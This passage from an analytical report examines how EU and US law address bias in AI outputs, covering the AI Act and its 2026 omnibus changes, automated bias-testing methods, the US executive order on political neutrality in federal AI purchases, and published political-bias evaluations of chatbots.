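An image generator might return 100 pictures of a chief executive, 97 of which show white men. Each picture would be unobjectionable on its own. A woman suing for direct discrimination would have to show that the set led to her being treated worse. The experiment with pictures of financial managers suggests that such images can change people's beliefs, but it could not show that an employer rejected a particular woman because of them. Hacker and colleagues expect this link to be too weak in many cases. They also doubt that the pictures are aggressive enough to be harassment.

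The table adapts their conclusions about the main kinds of output.

| Output | Direct discrimination | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning statement | Generally no | Possible |
| Hate speech | Yes, if linked to a decision such as hiring | Yes |
| Harmful stereotype | Generally no | Generally no |
| Skewed set of pictures | Generally no | Generally no |
| Offensive or wrong label for a person | Disputed | Possible |

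The last row includes Google's photo software, which once labelled Black people as gorillas. Hacker and colleagues consider this harassment because the service worked for Black users but degraded them.

They propose several changes to the law, including extending Article 10's data duties to general-purpose models and recognising harm to a group's standing even when nobody loses a job or a loan. For the second, they draw on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court found segregated schools unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good. They also discuss compulsory testing and audits, randomised output, mandatory inclusive content and "a corridor of permissible output".

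Extending Article 10 would be of limited help. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably predict a model's output from its training data alone, and the caption problem shows that a model trained on a balanced collection can still learn to draw mostly men. A duty to test the output would address the problem more directly. A corridor might suit images of chief executives, because lawmakers could set upper and lower limits on the share of women without having to agree on one correct figure. Mandatory inclusive content is riskier, because a rule that ignored historical context could require the kind of error Gemini made in 2024.

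A new individual right would work better for the demeaning answer than for the pictures. A Roma customer can show a court the sentence and explain the injury. Millions of women would have the same claim about the pictures, and judges would have to choose a baseline during a lawsuit. A regulator that can order repeated tests is better placed to choose one.

### Turning "examine for bias" into a test

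Even where Article 10 applies, it gives no method for finding bias in free text. A credit-scoring program approves or refuses each applicant, so a tester can compare approval rates. But a chatbot that discusses loans might give everyone accurate information and still sound more discouraging to some people.

Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code* turns the AI Act's high-risk requirements and some related duties into 43 pass-or-fail checks that software can run before and after a system's release. To test for bias, the software sends the same request many times, changing one detail about the user, such as age, income, region or gender. It then measures eight features of the answers: positive or negative tone, emphasis on risk or opportunity, hedging, forcefulness, reading level, number of claims, disclaimers or refusals, and use of specific figures. The system passes if none of the eight differs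 significantly between groups, after a correction for running eight tests.

They tested it with 500 requests to a financial advice chatbot. Three of the eight features varied with the user's apparent background, most strongly the emphasis on risk and the forcefulness of the advice. The whole set of checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit, including bias, in 18 hours instead of 72. Human review took 14 of the 18 hours. In a second trial, on a system that writes marketing text, two features of beauty-product descriptions varied with the intended customer.

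Openly declared measures are better than an auditor's private judgement because critics can dispute them. But whether a chatbot passes depends too much on how many answers are tested. Suppose a chatbot adds disclaimers to 50% of its answers to men and 60% of its answers to women, and the other seven features don't differ. With 250 answers per group and the usual 5% significance level, it would pass. With 10,000 answers per group, a chatbot with a gap of only two points would fail. A company could therefore improve its chances of passing by testing fewer answers. A legal test should set a minimum sample size and a maximum acceptable gap.

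A difference can also be justified. Pension advice should differ for a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old, so someone still has to decide which differences are unfair. The test compares how a system treats different users, not whom it portrays, so a chatbot that told every user the same story about a male chief executive would pass on all eight features. Paul and Nandy accept that their measures will miss some biases and that two systems are too few to validate the method.

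Their legal labels are also too broad, because Article 10 concerns data and the eight features describe output. The marketing system wasn't high-risk, so its skewed descriptions did not breach Article 10, even though they were recorded under it in the trial. Paul and Nandy thought three problems could lead to a fine, but none of the three concerned bias.

Results can also depend on settings that users change, as Zollo and colleagues found with guidance weights. A useful legal test would therefore specify the settings, the wordings of the request and how many times to repeat each one, and would need revising as products change.

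### The flexible parts of the Act

The AI Act leaves much of this detail to instruments that can change without a new statute:

- **Standards.** European standards bodies write technical methods for meeting the high-risk requirements. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the duties it covers.
- **Codes of practice.** Companies and other experts help write codes for general-purpose models and for marking generated content. These don't create the same presumption, but the Commission assesses whether they are adequate.
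- **Sandboxes.** Each member state must have at least one supervised testing scheme for AI running by August 2027, alone or with other countries. The AI Office, part of the Commission, may run another at EU level.
- **Delegated acts.** The Commission can change specified parts of the law within limits set by Parliament and the Council. For example, it can add high-risk uses in areas the Act already lists, such as education and employment.

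The Act's approach to hiring software resembles what supporters of agile governance could reasonably want, a permanent duty with a test that can be revised. A standard could specify how many applications to test and which gaps count as bias. For a public chatbot's stories, the Act contains no explicit permanent duty that such a test could support. The Commission's power to add high-risk uses would not help much, because general storytelling falls outside the listed areas.

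The quickest first step would be to revise the code of practice so that signatories must always assess large-scale discrimination as a risk and publish tests in several languages. This would not need a vote in Parliament, but signing the code is voluntary, and a company could argue that skewed pictures are not serious enough to be a systemic risk.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the digital omnibus in November 2025. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline for most high-risk duties.

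| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

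The delay may last much longer for some products. If a company starts selling a hiring tool to private employers before December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design. This rewards companies for releasing a tool just before the deadline and leaving its design unchanged, even though the people applying for jobs could change.

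The omnibus also changed the rule on using sensitive data to look for bias. Data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. An employer that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't easily tell whether its software treats ethnic groups differently. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, including general-purpose models.

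To use sensitive data to correct bias, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also secure the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article explicitly does not oblige companies outside the original high-risk duty to look for bias.

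This permission will probably do little to help test generated stories and pictures for bias. An auditor can count fictional chief executives without learning anything about a real person, and Paul and Nandy's method uses invented users. Gender isn't in the restricted category, so developers never needed special permission to test for gender bias. Article 4a is more useful for checking whether a chatbot gives its real users worse answers because of their ethnicity. Even then, the ban on access by other parties could prevent an independent auditor from checking the company's analysis.

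### Adaptation or retreat

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the omnibus as help for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the omnibus for not simplifying it enough. Someone worried about bias could agree that the EU had bought time, but object because the delay postpones those demands.

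Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce them. Requiring companies to test for bias before anyone had agreed on a method could have produced a lot of paperwork and few comparable results. But lawmakers were not responding to evidence about bias. Most of the high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody could have learned whether they worked. The delay also weakened the case for fixed rules, because companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money that less careful rivals could put off spending.

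The new ban is a clearer example of adaptation. The European Parliament and Council responded to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as general systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or others report.

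This shows that European lawmakers can write a binding duty about the output of a general-purpose system in about a year. They could use the same structure for demeaning content by requiring correction after complaints and reasonable safeguards against foreseeable and reproducible attacks on protected groups. This structure would be harder to apply to skewed sets of pictures, because a single picture of a male chief executive is not a clear wrong in the way that a single sexual image made without consent is.

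The omnibus is therefore not much of an adaptation or a retreat for biased stories and pictures, because it postponed duties that mostly did not cover them and permitted more testing without requiring it. The retreat is more serious for hiring and credit, where people can miss out on a job or a loan because of a biased system. Until December 2027, applicants must rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law, which usually help only after the harm has happened.

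## The United States order on political bias in federal AI

The European Union treats bias mainly as unequal treatment of protected groups. In the United States, President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. The order targets political slant, and it counts some attempts to correct demographic bias as slant. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy.

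### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to favour one party would break this rule, but a published one might not. It is less clear how the rule applies to slant that a model picked up unintentionally from its training data.

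The order gives three examples of the problem. The first is the historical images that Google's Gemini produced in 2024, although the order does not name the company. The order attributes them to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. In the third, a model answered that nobody should "misgender" another person, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

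Unlike requests for pictures of the Founding Fathers, most requests have no historical record showing who should appear. The order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". In the earlier example of a regulator's test, the company added an instruction that raised women's share of the pictures of chief executives from 12% to 30%, close to the real figure. Such a change makes the pictures more accurate, as truth-seeking requires, but it also deliberately alters how the sexes are represented. The order does not resolve this conflict. It also lists discrimination by race or sex as a form of DEI, so a vendor could not use the order to defend a hiring tool that marks women down.

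### From the order to contract terms

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had 120 days to issue guidance and took 141. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

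- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for the hidden instructions, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy another government's rules. A company might therefore have to disclose changes it made to its model for the EU's AI Act. Agencies should make these terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. For image generators, the main subject of the order's first example, Vought asks agencies to follow the guidance on documents only "where practicable".

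Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out procedures in February. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) followed on 8 May with a contract clause. The order forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements, but the clause also requires that a model "not systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever the developer intended. Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, re-check the model every year and fix faults at their own cost. If they do not, the department can withhold payment. The clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

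The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory but that military departments can adapt the template wording to the risk of each purchase.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, made the most revealing changes. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), restored the reference to DEI that OMB had dropped. GSA (2026) then published a second draft in June for more comments. The table compares the first draft with the final clause, as Will (2026) describes it in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

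| Subject | First draft | Final clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A neutral tool, free of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Government tests | Bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things | The same subjects |
| Suspending a model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
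| Cost of removing a model after termination | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor's share capped at 25% of the order's value |

The clause took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), formal rulemaking still has to follow. GSA softened the standard but widened its power to suspend a model. Vendors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request.

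### Arguments for and against

The order's main argument is that a government should hesitate to regulate private products but has a duty not to spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. This is a reasonable position for either party. A federal employee who uses a model to summarise public comments or draft a letter may not notice its slant, and the experiments with writing assistants found that slanted suggestions can shift writers' opinions without their noticing. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that Democrats worry about the reverse, that the order could make chatbots tilt to the right.

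The argument is strongest for disclosure. A buyer can read a hidden instruction and judge it, and the vendor knows what to hand over. Neutrality is harder to put into a contract. Read literally, the Energy clause forbids a model from disadvantaging any viewpoint, but a truthful answer about the causes of recent global warming disadvantages the view that humans are not responsible. Someone has to decide which questions have a factual answer and which call for two sides, and the two principles don't explain how.

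In August 2026 four civil society groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked GSA to remove the neutrality terms. They argued that the terms are technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse, since the government could apply undefined standards using its own tests (EPIC, 2026). Many contractors resell or adapt another company's model, and a trade coalition quoted in Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) wrote that such firms cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality".

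The final clause addressed some of these objections. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls it less open to political use than the drafts, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Their concern is understandable given how Trump presented the policy. At the signing, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). After that, a vendor might reasonably expect officials to look harder for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant.

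Other critics think the rules are too weak. Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts. The two complaints can both be right, because officials have the most freedom to choose whom to pursue when the standard is vague and there is little routine checking.

The order may also discourage work against stereotypes. Its list of DEI concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a developer might avoid research on either in case a customer sees it as ideological. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, told Michigan Public (2025) that companies feared having to undo protections that "might be seen as woke". This is a prediction, and the Energy clause's requirement to test for demographic bias is evidence against it. Researchers could test the prediction by running the same stereotype audit on each company's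 models from before and after the order. *When LLMs Imagine People* found renewed bias in GPT-5, but OpenAI released that model only two weeks after the signing, too soon to attribute the bias to the order.

### How developers measure political slant

Two large developers published tests of political bias within four months of the order. Fortune (2025) links such work to the new purchasing rules, though Anthropic had reported on political bias with each new model since February 2025, five months before the order was signed.

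OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one version asks about the border's role in security and the economy, and another describes an invasion. The GPT-5 thinking model then grades each answer for five faults:

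- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, which produced little, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. The overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so a model that agreed with users on both sides could score the same as one that always leaned left.

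OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how often political answers are biased. If one answer in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political answer in ten was biased. OpenAI wrote the standard, supplied the grader and tested its own models. The test questions were in American English, and the models answered without web search.

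Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to paired requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from two opposing positions, such as an essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The last column of the table shows whether the model ran with its developer's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation.

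| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may have little to do with the models themselves. Gemini scored highest without such a prompt, which suggests that good scores do not depend on having one.

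Anthropic tried other graders to check whether Claude favoured itself. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, while people in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. This agreement does not rule out a bias shared by both models. The two models differed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

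The test mainly covers American politics and single questions rather than long conversations. It also rewards symmetry, which can conflict with truth-seeking when the evidence favours one side. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, so critics can change the criteria and rerun the test.

### Independent tests

Schaul's test for The Washington Post, published in June 2026, checked whether answers to political questions gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. This is compatible with the high scores of earlier Claude models in Anthropic's test, because a model can write equally good essays for two parties on request and still lean one way when asked a direct question.

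The Post's method probably exaggerated the lean, because its 30-word limit on answers left little room for a second argument. The Post also classed some positions as right-wing that many conservatives reject, such as conquering new territory for resources. But the two models marketed as alternatives leaned the same way. xAI's Grok 4.3 produced more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still presented only the left-leaning side more often than only the right-leaning side. Arya, which the social media company Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Either slant from the training data is very hard to remove, or the scoring counted too many ordinary answers as left-wing.

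Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes designed for people and found that all but Grok had changed little in response to the political shift in Washington. This is some evidence against the fear that companies would quickly move their models to the right. But quiz answers are a weak guide to longer answers, just as multiple-choice tests missed the stereotypes in stories.

### When elections change the target

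OMB and GSA used several methods that supporters of agile governance recommend. OMB's guidance expires after two years unless its director extends it, users can report bad answers, and GSA revised its clause after two rounds of comments. The revisions made the clause easier for vendors to follow, but they were not based on measurements of how slanted the models were and did not settle what neutrality means.

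If models are tested yearly, a four-year presidential term allows only about four rounds of tests against the same target. A new president could revoke the order on the first day and tell agencies to look for racial and gender skews instead, and the earlier results would not show whether models had improved on the new target. Federal policy has already changed once, when OMB replaced the previous administration's AI purchasing memos in April 2025. A developer that expects another change has little reason to alter a model deeply, and may prefer a system prompt that it can rewrite after each election.

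The danger is greater when officials can change a test without explaining why. GSA's first draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret, so a vendor that failed would not have known whether its model had become more slanted or officials had changed their standard. If the government published the questions and answers, a later administration or its opponents could score the same material by a different definition. Appointing testers for terms longer than a president's would also help, if one party could not choose them all.

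Congress could set the goal by statute, which a new president could not revoke alone. But a majority could write its own idea of neutrality into the law, and the next majority might need years to remove it. A safer statute would impose the duties that both parties want when they are out of power, such as disclosing hidden instructions and publishing test results, and leave the definition of slant open to revision.
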